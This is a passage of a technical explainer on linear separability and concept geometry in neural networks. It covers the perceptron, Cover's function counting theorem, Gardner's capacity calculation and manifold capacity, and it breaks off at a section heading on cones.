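# Linear separability and manifold geometry of concepts in neural networks, from the perceptron to language models

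## What does it mean for a network's concepts to be linearly separable?

Two sets of points in a plane are linearly separable if a straight line can divide them, with all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other. In three dimensions the divider is a flat plane, and in higher dimensions it is a hyperplane. The idea applies to neural networks because a network turns each input, such as an image, a sound or a word, into a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Pictures of dogs form one set of points in that space and pictures of cats another. The two concepts are linearly separable if the network arranges these sets so that a hyperplane can divide them. Researchers have studied versions of this problem since the late 1950s.

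### Activation vectors and the residual stream

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. One common function, the ReLU, outputs zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged. Training sets the weights and biases. The list of numbers a layer produces for an input is called its activation vector, or representation, for that input. A layer of 1,000 units produces 1,000 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space.

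Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most current models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector, combines it with information from other tokens, and adds the result back in, so the vector has the same number of entries from the first layer to the last. A language model yields one activation vector per layer for each token, whereas an image network yields one per layer for each picture. Representing a whole sentence as a single point therefore requires choosing one token's vector, often the last one, or averaging the vectors.

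### Hyperplanes and convex hulls

A hyperplane in N dimensions is the set of points x that satisfy w·x + b = 0, where w is a list of N weights, b is a single number, and w·x is the sum w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N. The weights set the direction the hyperplane faces, and b shifts it away from the origin. The value of w·x + b is positive on one side of the hyperplane and negative on the other. Two sets of points are linearly separable if some choice of w and b makes w·x + b positive for every point in one set and negative for every point in the other.

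We can prove that two sets are linearly separable by finding one pair of w and b that separates them. Since we can't try every hyperplane, we use convex hulls to prove that two sets are not separable. The convex hull of a set contains all weighted averages of its points, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. In the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Two finite sets are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls share no points.

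If the hulls share a point p, no hyperplane can separate the sets. The value of w·x + b at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of the values at those points, so a separating hyperplane would make the value at p both positive, as an average of positive numbers, and negative, as an average of negative ones. If the hulls do not meet, there is a closest pair of points, one from each hull, and the hyperplane that perpendicularly bisects the segment between them has each hull entirely on its own side. This hyperplane also keeps the greatest possible distance from both sets, and that distance is the margin.

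Paul Kirchberger proved in 1902 that if no hyperplane separates two sets of points in N dimensions, then the same is true of some subset of at most N + 2 of those points (four in the plane).

### The perceptron and its learning rule

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, simulated the first perceptron in 1957 and then had it built as a machine, the Mark I Perceptron. In one version, 400 photocells fed 512 "association units" through fixed random wiring, and eight response units took weighted sums of those units' outputs. Only these weights could change, and electric motors adjusted them. Today, "perceptron" means a single unit that outputs +1 when w·x + b is positive and −1 otherwise.

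Every input gets an extra coordinate fixed at 1, so that b becomes one more weight, and all weights start at zero. The learning rule then goes through the examples one at a time, each with a label y of +1 or −1. If the sign of w·x agrees with y, the weights stay the same. If it disagrees, or if w·x is exactly zero, the rule replaces w with w + yx. This correction moves the unit towards the right answer on that example, but it can make the unit get another example wrong.

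For example, take the four corners of a square, with coordinates of +1 or −1, and label a corner +1 if at least one of its coordinates is +1 (logical OR).

| Corner (x₁, x₂) | Label y | b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ | Weights (b, w₁, w₂) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | −1 | 0, mistake | (−1, 1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | +1 | −1, mistake | (0, 2, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | +1 | −2, mistake | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | +1 | 3, correct | (1, 1, 1) |

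On the second pass, all four answers are correct, so the rule stops. The boundary is the line 1 + x₁ + x₂ = 0, which separates the corner (−1, −1) from the other three.

The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that this always happens when the examples are linearly separable. The lecture notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) give the usual form. Let R be the length of the longest input vector, and let γ (gamma) be the margin, meaning that some weight vector u of length 1 satisfies y(u·x) ≥ γ for every example. The rule then makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes. Neither the number of examples nor the number of dimensions appears in the bound. In the example above, R² is 3 and γ² is 1/3, so the bound is nine mistakes, and the rule made three. If the same corners have coordinates of 0 and 1 instead, R² is still 3 but γ² falls to 1/9, so the bound rises to 27. The rule makes nine mistakes when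 run in the same order.

Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, remarked that the perceptron convergence theorem was among the most often re-proved results in the field, and offered a proof that he hoped would be the last. The proof bounds the length of the weight vector w, which starts at zero, from below and above. Each mistake adds at least γ to u·w, so after k mistakes w has length at least kγ. Corrections happen only when y(w·x) is zero or negative, so each one adds at most R² to the squared length of w, and the length is at most R√k. Combining the two bounds gives kγ ≤ R√k, and hence k ≤ (R/γ)².

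If no hyperplane separates the examples, the rule never settles.

### XOR and the added coordinate

The smallest case of that kind is XOR, the "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. There are 16 functions of two binary inputs, and a single linear unit can compute all of them except XOR and its negation. XOR is true at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and false at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The convex hulls of these two pairs are the diagonals of a square. They cross at (½, ½), so no line separates the pairs.

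Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, wrote out the conditions for the negation of XOR, which is true when the inputs agree. Suppose that αx₁ + βx₂ exceeds a threshold θ exactly in those cases. The input (0, 0) requires θ to be negative. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) require α and β each to be at most θ, so their sum is at most 2θ, which is less than θ. But the input (1, 1) requires the sum to be greater than θ, so no such α, β and θ exist.

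Adding a third coordinate, the product x₁x₂, makes the two classes linearly separable. The four points become (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), so only the last moves off the original plane. The quantity 2x₁x₂ − x₁ − x₂ is 0 when the inputs agree and −1 when they differ, so the plane where this quantity equals −½ separates the classes. The third coordinate adds no information, since the first two determine it, but it puts the existing information into a form in which a flat boundary is enough.

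In a network, a hidden unit (one between input and output) can supply this coordinate. For binary inputs, a unit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are on computes the product exactly. Networks can also learn such a solution through training. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) discusses an experiment from *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the book behind the 1980s revival of neural networks, in which a simulated network learned XOR after 2,232 training cycles. He left open whether to be more impressed that the network learned at all or that it learned so slowly.

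### What Minsky and Papert proved

The perceptrons in Minsky and Papert's theorems take a weighted vote among fixed yes-or-no functions of an image. Only the vote is adjustable, which is why they are called single-layer perceptrons. Minsky and Papert defined the order of a property as the smallest k for which such a vote can compute it from functions that each depend on at most k points of the image. XOR has order 2. Convexity has order at most 3, because a figure is not convex when two of its points have a midpoint outside it, and checking this takes only three points.

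Parity, whether the number of black points is odd, has the highest order possible, meaning that at least one first-stage function must depend on every point of the image. Rearranging the points does not change the parity, so we can average the weights over all rearrangements to make the vote depend only on the number n of black points. If each function depends on at most k points, the vote is then a polynomial in n of degree at most k. To compute parity, this polynomial must switch between positive and non-positive values at every step from n = 0 to the full image. A polynomial of degree k can switch at most k times, so k must be at least the number of points in the image.

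The order of connectedness (whether a figure is all in one piece) grows without limit as the image grows. Minsky and Papert (1969) noted in *Perceptrons* that on a grid of 100 by 100 points, some first-stage functions must each depend on many hundreds of points. They also objected to how their contemporaries cited the convergence theorem, because a machine with finitely many weight settings will eventually find a correct one just by trying them all. The useful question is how fast it learns, and for some geometric patterns the learning time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the image. The margin γ in the bound (R/γ)² matters for the same reason, since a separating hyperplane with a tiny margin may exist but take too long to find.

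These results concern first stages made of small, fixed functions and do not show that larger networks fail. The 1967 paper proves that a weighted vote can compute any property if the first stage includes every "mask", a function that checks whether all points of a given set are black, though the resources required grow. Minsky and Papert also did not prove a comparable limit for networks with several trained layers. In a 1971 progress report for Project MAC, an MIT research programme, they wrote that virtually nothing was known about machines whose first stage consists of threshold units, and that they believed such machines could do little more than a low-order perceptron. The later record of trained multilayer networks has gone against this conjecture. Many readers nevertheless took the book as a proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Papert attributed this to a habit in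 AI research of judging mechanisms as universally good or bad, and pointed out that more than half of the book consists of findings in the perceptron's favour.

### Why linear readout matters

The last step of most networks is a linear readout. An image classifier has one weight vector and one bias for each category, computes a score w·x + b for each from the final activation vector, and outputs the category with the highest score. The difference between two categories' scores also has the form w·x + b, so the boundary where they tie is a hyperplane. The classifier can label every dog and cat correctly only if the final activation vectors for dogs are linearly separable from those for cats. A language model similarly scores each token in its vocabulary as the possible next token by applying that token's weight vector to the final residual stream vector, usually after rescaling it.

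Linear readout also takes place inside the network. Every unit computes w·x + b before its nonlinearity, and a ReLU unit is active only on the side of a hyperplane where that sum is positive. If a hyperplane separates a concept at one layer, a single unit in the next layer can pick the concept out. Otherwise the network has to process it further first, as with XOR. Linear separability therefore requires more than the presence of information. A photograph's pixels contain all the information the network receives about whether it shows a dog, but a weighted sum of pixels is a poor dog detector. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021), a review of work on brains and artificial networks, describes a proposal by neuroscientists that the visual system solves the same problem in stages, by "untangling" its representations of objects until they are linearly separable.

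With enough dimensions and few enough points, a hyperplane can separate the points under almost any labelling, meaningful or not. Even when a linear classifier trained on activation vectors (a linear probe) finds a separating hyperplane, the network itself may not use that boundary.

### Two senses of "manifold"

In the OR and XOR examples, each input was a single point, whereas a concept covers many inputs. Chung and Abbott use the example of telling dogs from cats. Photographs of dogs differ in viewing angle, size and breed, and each produces a different activation vector. The category manifold for "dog" is the set of activation vectors for all inputs in the category, in practice a cloud of sampled points. It is also called an object manifold or concept manifold. In a brain, the cloud spreads further because neurons respond slightly differently each time the same picture appears. An artificial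 network that runs without added randomness gives the same vector every time, so the spread comes from the inputs alone. For a word in a language model, the spread comes largely from the word's different contexts.

The term "manifold" is used loosely here. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space up close, as the surface of a sphere does. Chung and Abbott acknowledge that the structures in real neural data often do not meet this definition, because the data are noisy and researchers sample only a few of the possible inputs. The convex-hull test does not require true manifolds and applies to any two finite clouds of points.

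A feature manifold is, more narrowly, a curve or surface along which a model represents the values of one ordered or continuous variable, such as a count or a date. This use of "manifold" is closer to the mathematical one. A well-studied example from neuroscience is the head direction system of mammals, where the activity for different headings lies on a ring. The main questions about a feature manifold are how the values are laid out along it and how it bends, rather than whether a hyperplane can separate it from another manifold, as with category manifolds.

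The bends also affect separability. Suppose a model represented the numbers 1 to 9 at points along a straight line. No hyperplane could separate 4, 5 and 6 from the rest, because they would lie inside the convex hull of the others. If the line bends into an arc, a single hyperplane can separate the middle three. The arc's second dimension makes the two groups linearly separable, just as adding the product x₁x₂ as a feature does for XOR.

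## How many points can a single linear unit separate?

A single linear unit can compute 14 of the 16 functions of two binary inputs. This count is one case of a general formula that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965. A dichotomy is a way of splitting a set of points into two groups. P points have 2^P dichotomies, since each point can go into either group. Cover's function counting theorem gives the number of these that a hyperplane can separate when the points lie in N dimensions.

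In this section the hyperplane always passes through the origin, so N is the number of adjustable weights. If the bias is treated as one more weight, as in the perceptron rule, N = 3 for points in a plane. The theorem also requires the points to be in general position, meaning that every set of N or fewer points is linearly independent. For points in a plane with a bias, no three can lie on a line. Points drawn at random from a continuous distribution are in general position with probability 1.

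### Deriving the count

Let C(P,N) be the number of separable dichotomies of P points, and suppose we add a new point x. Many weight vectors w produce each separable dichotomy of the old points. If w·x has the same sign for all of them, the new point can join only one of the two groups. If w·x is positive for some and negative for others, the new point can join either group, so one old dichotomy becomes two. C(P+1,N) therefore equals C(P,N) plus the number of old dichotomies that let the new point join either group.

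To count these, note that the weight vectors producing a given dichotomy form a convex set. A straight path from a vector with w·x > 0 to one with w·x < 0 stays inside the set and crosses w·x = 0 on the way. The new point is therefore free exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through it. The weight vectors with w·x = 0 form a space of N−1 dimensions, and within that space only the projections of the old points matter. These projections are P points in general position in N−1 dimensions, so the number of dichotomies that leave x free is C(P,N−1). This gives the recursion:

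C(P+1,N) = C(P,N) + C(P,N−1)

A single point can go into either group, so C(1,N) = 2. A unit with no weights cannot separate any points, so C(P,0) = 0. The recursion then gives every other value of C(P,N).

| Points P | All dichotomies | Separable, N = 2 | Separable, N = 3 | Separable, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
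| 5 | 32 | 10 | 22 | 30 |
| 6 | 64 | 12 | 32 | 52 |

Each entry is the sum of the entry above it and that entry's left-hand neighbour, as in Pascal's triangle. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, unrolls the recursion back to a single point. The coefficients that build up are binomial coefficients, and each multiplies a starting value of 2 or 0. The result is:

C(P,N) = 2 × [ (P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1) ]

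For P = 4 and N = 3 this is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible dichotomies. When the points are the corners of a square, the two that no line can produce are XOR and its negation. Other arrangements of four points in a plane also have exactly two. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them, and swapping the labels gives the second.

The formula is much older than the perceptron. In *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, submitted in 1966, Cover and Efron credit it to the 19th-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli, who generalised a result that Jakob Steiner had proved in two and three dimensions in 1826. Schläfli counted the regions into which P hyperplanes through the origin cut N-dimensional space. This is equivalent to counting dichotomies, with points and weights exchanged. Each point x defines a hyperplane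 w·x = 0 in the space of weight vectors, and crossing it changes the label that the unit gives to x, so each region contains all the weight vectors for one dichotomy. Cover's *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), a forerunner of the 1965 paper, lists Robert Winder, R. D. Joseph and others who had already applied the count to linearly separable partitions.

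### Two points per weight

When P is at most N, the sum includes every binomial coefficient, so it equals 2^(P−1), and all 2^P dichotomies are separable. A linear probe trained on fewer examples than it has weights can therefore fit any labels. When P = 2N, the sum contains the first half of the coefficients (2N−1 choose k). The coefficients are symmetric, so the sum equals half of 2^(2N−1), and exactly half of all dichotomies are separable. The table shows this at P = 4 for N = 2 and at P = 6 for N = 3.

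The fraction C(P,N)/2^P is the probability that P−1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most N−1 heads. Cover showed that if we add randomly labelled points one at a time, the number that remain separable follows the same distribution as the number of tosses needed to get N heads. Its mean and median are both 2N. This confirmed a conjecture by J. Koford and agreed with experiments by Koford and R. Brown on trained threshold units. The capacity of a perceptron, defined as the number of random points per dimension at which half of all dichotomies are no longer separable, is 2.

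The transition becomes sharper as N grows, because the proportion of heads in a long series of tosses stays close to one half. With N = 10, about 91% of dichotomies are separable at 15 points and about 15% at 25 points. With N = 100, all but about 2 in 100,000 are separable at 150 points, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 are separable at 250. Orhan approximates the separable fraction for large P by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than (2N − P)/√P. The drop therefore spans a number of points proportional to √N, which becomes a smaller share of 2N as N grows.

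The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a different threshold from capacity, is the size of the largest set of points for which every dichotomy is separable. For hyperplanes through the origin, it is N. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) describes it as an existential threshold, since one favourable set of points is enough to establish it. Capacity concerns most dichotomies of almost all sets, so it predicts whether a typical dichotomy is separable, while a guarantee that covers every dichotomy depends on the VC dimension. Between N and 2N points, some dichotomies are not separable, but in high dimensions they are a tiny minority. In the example with 150 points and N = 100, more than 10^40 dichotomies are not separable, yet a randomly chosen one almost certainly is.

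The same count applies to curved boundaries if their equations are linear in the adjustable coefficients. Cover replaced each point with a list of measurements, such as its coordinates and their products, and counted the ways a hyperplane could separate the points in the space of measurements. A general conic section has six coefficients, so its capacity is 12 points, compared with 6 for a straight line. General position then requires that no six points lie on the same conic.

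Even after a linear unit fits its training set, the label of a new point may be undetermined. The recursion gives a probability of C(P,N−1)/C(P,N) that the new point could still go into either group. For large N, this probability is 1 up to P = 2N and then falls as 1/(P/N − 1), so with 3N training points half of all new points are still undetermined. Cover concluded that the usual intuition about "a large number" of training patterns was misleading for random labels. He left out the tendency of real categories to cluster, which makes new points easier to classify.

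### When the points are not in general position

Linear dependence reduces the count. Suppose three of four points in a plane lie on a line. No hyperplane can separate the middle one from the other two, so only 6 of the 8 dichotomies of those three are separable. The fourth point can join either group in each case, which gives 12 separable dichotomies instead of 14. The corners of a cube, which represent the eight possible inputs of three binary variables, are another example because the four corners of each face lie in one plane. The formula gives 128 separable dichotomies for P = 8 and N = 4, but a linear unit can compute only 104 of the 256 functions of three binary inputs.

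Häberle and Bölcskei proved bounds on the count for any set of points. Let r be the number of dimensions the points span, and let s be the largest number such that every set of s points is linearly independent. If s equals r, the count is C(P,s). If s is positive but smaller than r, the count lies strictly between C(P,s) and C(P,r). In the example with three points on a line, s is 2 and r is 3, and the count of 12 lies between 8 and 14.

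Activation vectors often occupy far fewer dimensions than a layer has units. If they lie in an s-dimensional subspace and are in general position within it, the capacity is 2s, regardless of the number of units. For data made up of several components, Häberle and Bölcskei found that the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any one component spans. Curvature raises the number of dimensions spanned, because a curve can span many dimensions even though a single number specifies a position along it.

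Shifting each point by a tiny random amount would restore general position and the full count of dichotomies. If we move the middle of the three points slightly off the line, all 14 dichotomies become possible, but the boundary for each of the two new ones must pass very close to points on both sides. For noisy data we therefore also need to know how many points a hyperplane can separate with a given margin.

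### Gardner's volume calculation

Cover's count is the same wherever the points lie, as long as they are in general position, but the margin is not. Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2020), in *Counting the learnable functions of geometrically structured data*, call Cover's theorem a milestone but note that it has proved hard to extend. In 1987 and 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated how much of the space of weight vectors solves a typical task, instead of counting dichotomies.

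The task has P = αN random patterns x, whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and each pattern has a random label y of +1 or −1. A weight vector w of length √N solves the task if y(w·x)/√N is at least κ (kappa) for every pattern, which means that every point lies on the correct side of the hyperplane, at a distance of at least κ. The patterns have length about √N, but their signed distances from a hyperplane in a random direction have a standard deviation of only 1, so a margin of κ = 1 is hard to achieve.

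Let Z, now called the Gardner volume, be the fraction of allowed weight vectors that solve the task. Each new pattern removes part of the sphere of weight vectors, and capacity is the value of α at which nothing is left. Capacity cannot be found from the average of Z. At zero margin, any given weight vector gets each random label right with probability ½, so the average is exactly 2^(−P) both below and above capacity. Far above capacity, the average comes from rare tasks that still have solutions.

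Gardner therefore averaged the logarithm of Z. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025) explain in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks* that Z behaves like a product of many random factors, and the average of such a product can be far from its typical value. For example, if ten factors are each 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, their average product is 1, but the typical product, with five of each, is about 0.24. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, whose average is close to its typical value.

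The average of a logarithm is hard to calculate directly, so the replica method uses averages of powers instead. For small n, Z^n is approximately 1 + n ln Z, so the average of ln Z is the limit of (⟨Z^n⟩ − 1)/n as n goes to zero, where ⟨·⟩ is an average over tasks. For a whole number n, Z^n is the probability that n independently chosen weight vectors, the replicas, all solve the same task.

For large N, the n sums w·x/√N are jointly Gaussian, and their correlations are the overlaps w·w′/N between pairs of weight vectors. Averaging over the random patterns therefore leaves an expression that depends only on the overlaps. The integral over the overlaps has the form of e raised to N times some function, so for large N it depends only on the function's value at a stationary point. The simplest assumption, replica symmetry, is that every pair of replicas has the same overlap q. The last step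 is to let n go to zero in a formula derived for whole numbers, which had no mathematical justification at the time.

The average of ln Z per weight is then the stationary value, over q, of

½ ln(1−q) + q/(2(1−q)) + α⟨ln H((κ + √q t)/√(1−q))⟩

where t is a standard Gaussian variable, the brackets average over it, and H(u) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds u. The first two terms describe how many weight vectors have a given overlap, and the third describes how many the patterns rule out.

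The overlap q measures how similar two typical solutions are. At zero margin it starts at 0 when there are no patterns, since two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. As patterns accumulate, the solutions crowd together, and q reaches 1 when the volume shrinks to nothing. Near q = 1, the second term grows as 1/(2(1−q)). The third term becomes negative at the same rate, because ln H(u) is close to −u²/2 for large positive u. The two cancel at capacity, which gives Gardner's margin formula:

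1/α(κ) = ∫ (t + κ)² e^(−t²/2)/√(2π) dt, for t from −κ to ∞

At κ = 0 the integral is taken over half of a Gaussian with variance 1, so it equals ½ and α = 2, which agrees with Cover's result. Capacity falls quickly as the margin grows.

| Margin κ | Integral | Capacity α | Random points at N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 961 |
| 1 | 1.92 | 0.52 | 520 |
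| 2 | 4.99 | 0.20 | 200 |

The formula can also be used to calculate the perceptron convergence bound (R/γ)². If all coordinates are +1 or −1, every pattern has length √N, and the bound becomes N/κ². With 1,000 weights and just under 961 random patterns, a margin of 0.5 is typically available, so the learning rule needs at most 4,000 corrections. As the number of patterns approaches 2,000, the available margin approaches zero and the bound grows without limit.

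Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, derived Gardner's results without replicas by working out how the solutions respond to adding one pattern and then one weight. His approach helps interpret the integral. We can think of t as the distance by which a new pattern would fall on the wrong side of a hyperplane chosen without it. If t is below −κ, the pattern already has enough margin and the weights don't need to change. Otherwise it falls short of the margin by t + κ, and the formula averages the squares of these shortfalls.

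Mézard also showed that replica symmetry assumes weak correlations across the solutions, both between different weights and between different patterns' distances from the boundary. This assumption is plausible for real-valued weights and a margin of zero or more, because the solutions then form a single convex region.

### Which results have proofs

Cover's count proves the value 2 at zero margin without the replica method. For positive margins, Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi proved Gardner's formula in 2002, according to *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024). Michel Talagrand later confirmed it by a somewhat different method, and *Another look at the Gardner problem* (Stojnic, 2013) gave a simpler proof. These proofs cover margins of zero or more. A negative margin allows points to lie slightly on the wrong side, and the solutions need not form a convex region.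 For negative margins, the formula gives only an upper bound, which can be too high for some margins, according to *Discrete perceptrons* (Stojnic, 2013).

Replica symmetry fails when every weight must be +1 or −1. Lucibello and Malatesta explain that the replica-symmetric calculation then puts capacity, where q reaches 1, at α = 4/π, or about 1.27. A capacity that high is impossible because N two-valued weights can store at most N bits, and each random label takes one bit. Werner Krauth and Mézard argued in 1989 that capacity is instead the point where the predicted number of solutions falls to one, at about 0.833 patterns per weight. *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* proved an upper bound of 0.847, and Lucibello and Malatesta report that mathematicians established the value 0.833 in 2024.

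### Networks with two layers

Gardner's method also gives estimates for networks with a hidden layer, where no simple count like Cover's is available. In *Solution Space and Storage Capacity of Fully Connected Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Nishiyama and Ohzeki (2024) analysed networks with N inputs, K hidden units and one output. Training changes only the hidden units' weights. The output weights are fixed, half at +1 and half at −1. Storage capacity is the number of random labelled patterns per trainable weight that the network can fit.

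Work from the 1990s, which Nishiyama and Ohzeki summarise, found that if the hidden units output only a sign, capacity per weight grows without limit as K increases, though only as the square root of log K. With smoother hidden units, capacity per weight stays finite. The table gives their values at zero margin for very wide networks. In the tree version, each hidden unit receives its own share of the inputs instead of all of them.

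| Hidden unit | Tree, replica-symmetric | Fully connected, replica-symmetric | Fully connected, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.93 | 5.50 | 3.81 |
| Error function (S-shaped) | 2.45 | 7.22 | 4.19 |
| Quadratic | 4 | 4 | 3.38 |

The corrected values come from a calculation that allows the solutions to form separate clusters, where solutions overlap more within a cluster than between clusters. The correction is large, which shows that replica symmetry is a poor assumption here. The corrected values are still estimates, and Nishiyama and Ohzeki describe the method as heuristic. Stojnic claims to have proved that the replica results for tree networks are at least upper bounds.

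On these estimates, a wide ReLU network stores almost twice as many random labels per weight as a single linear unit. Most of its advantage in total capacity comes from its K hidden units giving it K times as many weights. The hidden units also divide the labeling task, because their weights are negatively correlated in the solutions. For ReLU and error-function units, this raises the replica-symmetric capacity of the fully connected network above that of the tree network.

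Fitting the labels may still be harder than the capacity suggests. A single unit's solutions form one convex region, and the perceptron rule always finds a solution if the margin is positive. In the ReLU network, the solution space splits into disjoint regions at about 0.9 patterns per weight, well below capacity. Past that point, renumbering a solution's hidden units gives an equally good solution in a different region.

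### Correlated patterns and unequal labels

Concepts in a trained network differ from Gardner's random task because similar inputs tend to have similar activation vectors and a concept often applies to only a small share of inputs. Correlation between patterns does not by itself change the capacity at zero margin. Cover's count requires only that the points be in general position, so if the labels are random and independent of the patterns, half of the dichotomies of 2N points are separable. Correlation can make the task harder when a margin is required, because if two similar patterns have opposite labels, the margin can be at most half the distance between them.

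Unequal labels raise the capacity. Nearly all dichotomies of a large set split it almost in half, so the overall count reveals little about concepts that apply to one input in ten. Gardner's method can handle them. Let f be the fraction of labels that are +1, give the unit an adjustable bias b, and write I(κ) for the integral in the margin formula. Patterns labelled +1 now need a margin of κ − b before the bias, and the others need κ + b, so the formula becomes

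1/α = f·I(κ − b) + (1 − f)·I(κ + b)

with b chosen to make the right-hand side as small as possible. At zero margin with f = 0.1, the best bias is about −0.86 and the capacity is about 3.9 patterns per weight. The unit does not store more information, because an uneven label is easier to guess. Each label carries about 0.47 bits instead of 1, so the total is about 1.8 bits per weight, compared with 2 for balanced labels.

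The task becomes easier still if similar patterns share a label. In the extreme case, the patterns form tight clusters, each with a single label. A hyperplane that separates the cluster centres with enough margin then also separates all the patterns. The limit of two per weight applies to the number of clusters, however many patterns each contains.

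## What changes when each category is a whole set of points?

The activation vectors of a real category rarely form a tight cluster, so the limit of two clusters per weight does not apply to them directly. In 2007 the neuroscientists James DiCarlo and David Cox proposed the untangling hypothesis to explain how the visual system handles this spread. In their account, the category manifolds of different objects are too tangled in the system's first stages for any hyperplane to separate them. Successive stages reshape the manifolds until a linear readout can separate the objects.

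Untangling does not require the spread to disappear. In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) pointed out that even late stages of vision, hearing and smell remain sensitive to physical details such as pose or intensity, so the manifolds there still have a size and a shape. To test the hypothesis, we need to know how much spread a linear readout can tolerate. They noted that no concrete measure of untangling existed.

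### Manifold capacity

Their theory extends Gardner's calculation from points to manifolds. Each of P category manifolds in N dimensions gets a random label, +1 or −1, that applies to all its points. A hyperplane through the origin separates the manifolds if every point lies on the correct side. Manifold capacity, α, is the largest ratio P/N at which such a hyperplane exists with high probability. Chung (2017) stresses in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* that the linear unit still classifies one activation vector at a time. The shared label only restricts which dichotomies count. If 100 categories have 1,000 sampled points each, there are 2^100,000 dichotomies of the points, but only 2^100 of them give all points in each category the same label.

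A manifold can contain infinitely many points, yet capacity remains finite and above zero. We can see this by resizing the manifolds without changing their shape. If they all shrink to their centres, the task becomes separating P points, so α = 2.

Now let them grow without limit, and suppose each one extends in D directions. If the weight vector w has any component along one of these directions, then moving far enough along it changes the sign of w·x, and the manifold crosses the boundary. The weight vector must therefore be orthogonal to every direction of every manifold. With random orientations this imposes PD separate conditions, which leaves N − PD dimensions for w. Within those dimensions each manifold looks like a single point, so Cover's result applies:

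P = 2(N − PD), and hence α = 1/(D + ½)

With N = 1,000 and D = 10, for example, the capacity is 95 manifolds. Their directions take up about 950 dimensions, and the remaining 48 or so are just enough to separate 95 points. Manifolds of finite size fall between the two extremes, so 1/α is between ½ and D + ½. These bounds are far apart when D is large, and the rest of the theory is used to calculate where a given shape falls between them.

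### Line segments and balls

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, first solved the problem for simple shapes. A line segment is a reasonable model of what happens when only the contrast of an image changes, because the response of each neuron then grows roughly in proportion. Each segment runs from x − Ru to x + Ru, where the coordinates of the centre x and the direction u are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. R is therefore half the segment's length relative to its centre's distance from the origin. At zero margin the capacity is given by

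1/α = ½ + (2/π) arctan R

As the segments lengthen, capacity falls from 2 at R = 0 to 1 at R = 1, and to ⅔ for lines of unlimited length. At R = 1, the endpoints x + u and x − u are statistically independent, so P segments are as hard to separate as 2P random points, and the limit of 2N points becomes N segments. Shorter segments are easier to separate because the two endpoints, which must share a label, are similar. Longer segments are harder because their endpoints lie in nearly opposite directions from the origin. Simulations with N = 200 agreed closely with the formula.

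A ball is the simplest shape with more than one dimension. It contains all points within a distance R of its centre along D random directions, again relative to the centre's distance from the origin. When D is large and R is small, Chung and her co-authors found that separating balls is equivalent to separating their centres with a larger margin:

α ≈ α₀(κ + R√D)

Here α₀(κ) is Gardner's capacity for points with margin κ. The R√D term arises because a typical weight vector has a projection of about 1 on each of the ball's D directions, so the projections have a combined length of about √D. The point of the ball nearest the boundary is then R√D closer to it than the centre is. For that point to have a margin of κ, the centre must have a margin of κ + R√D.

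For dimension D = 25 and radius R = 0.2, the extra margin is R√D = 0.2 × 5 = 1, so at κ = 0 the capacity is about 0.52. Halving the radius halves the extra margin and raises capacity to about 0.96. Reducing the dimension from 25 to 12 instead raises capacity only to about 0.75, because the extra margin is proportional to the square root of the dimension.

The approximation requires R to be of order 1/√D. For larger balls, capacity at zero margin is roughly (1 + 1/R²)/D, because turning the hyperplane more nearly parallel to the balls lets it separate more of them. The 2017 paper covers both cases by dividing the margin by √(1 + R²), the typical length of a point on the ball as a multiple of the centre's length. The table compares the approximations with the exact formula for D = 25 and zero margin.

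| Radius R | Exact α | α₀(R√D) | α₀(R√D/√(1+R²)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.038 | 0.074 |
| Unlimited | 0.039 | 0 | 0.038 |

In 1,000 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate about 540 balls of radius 0.2 but only 77 of radius 1. For balls of radius 1, the exact capacity is 2/(D + 1), where D is the dimension of each ball.

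### The distance to a cone

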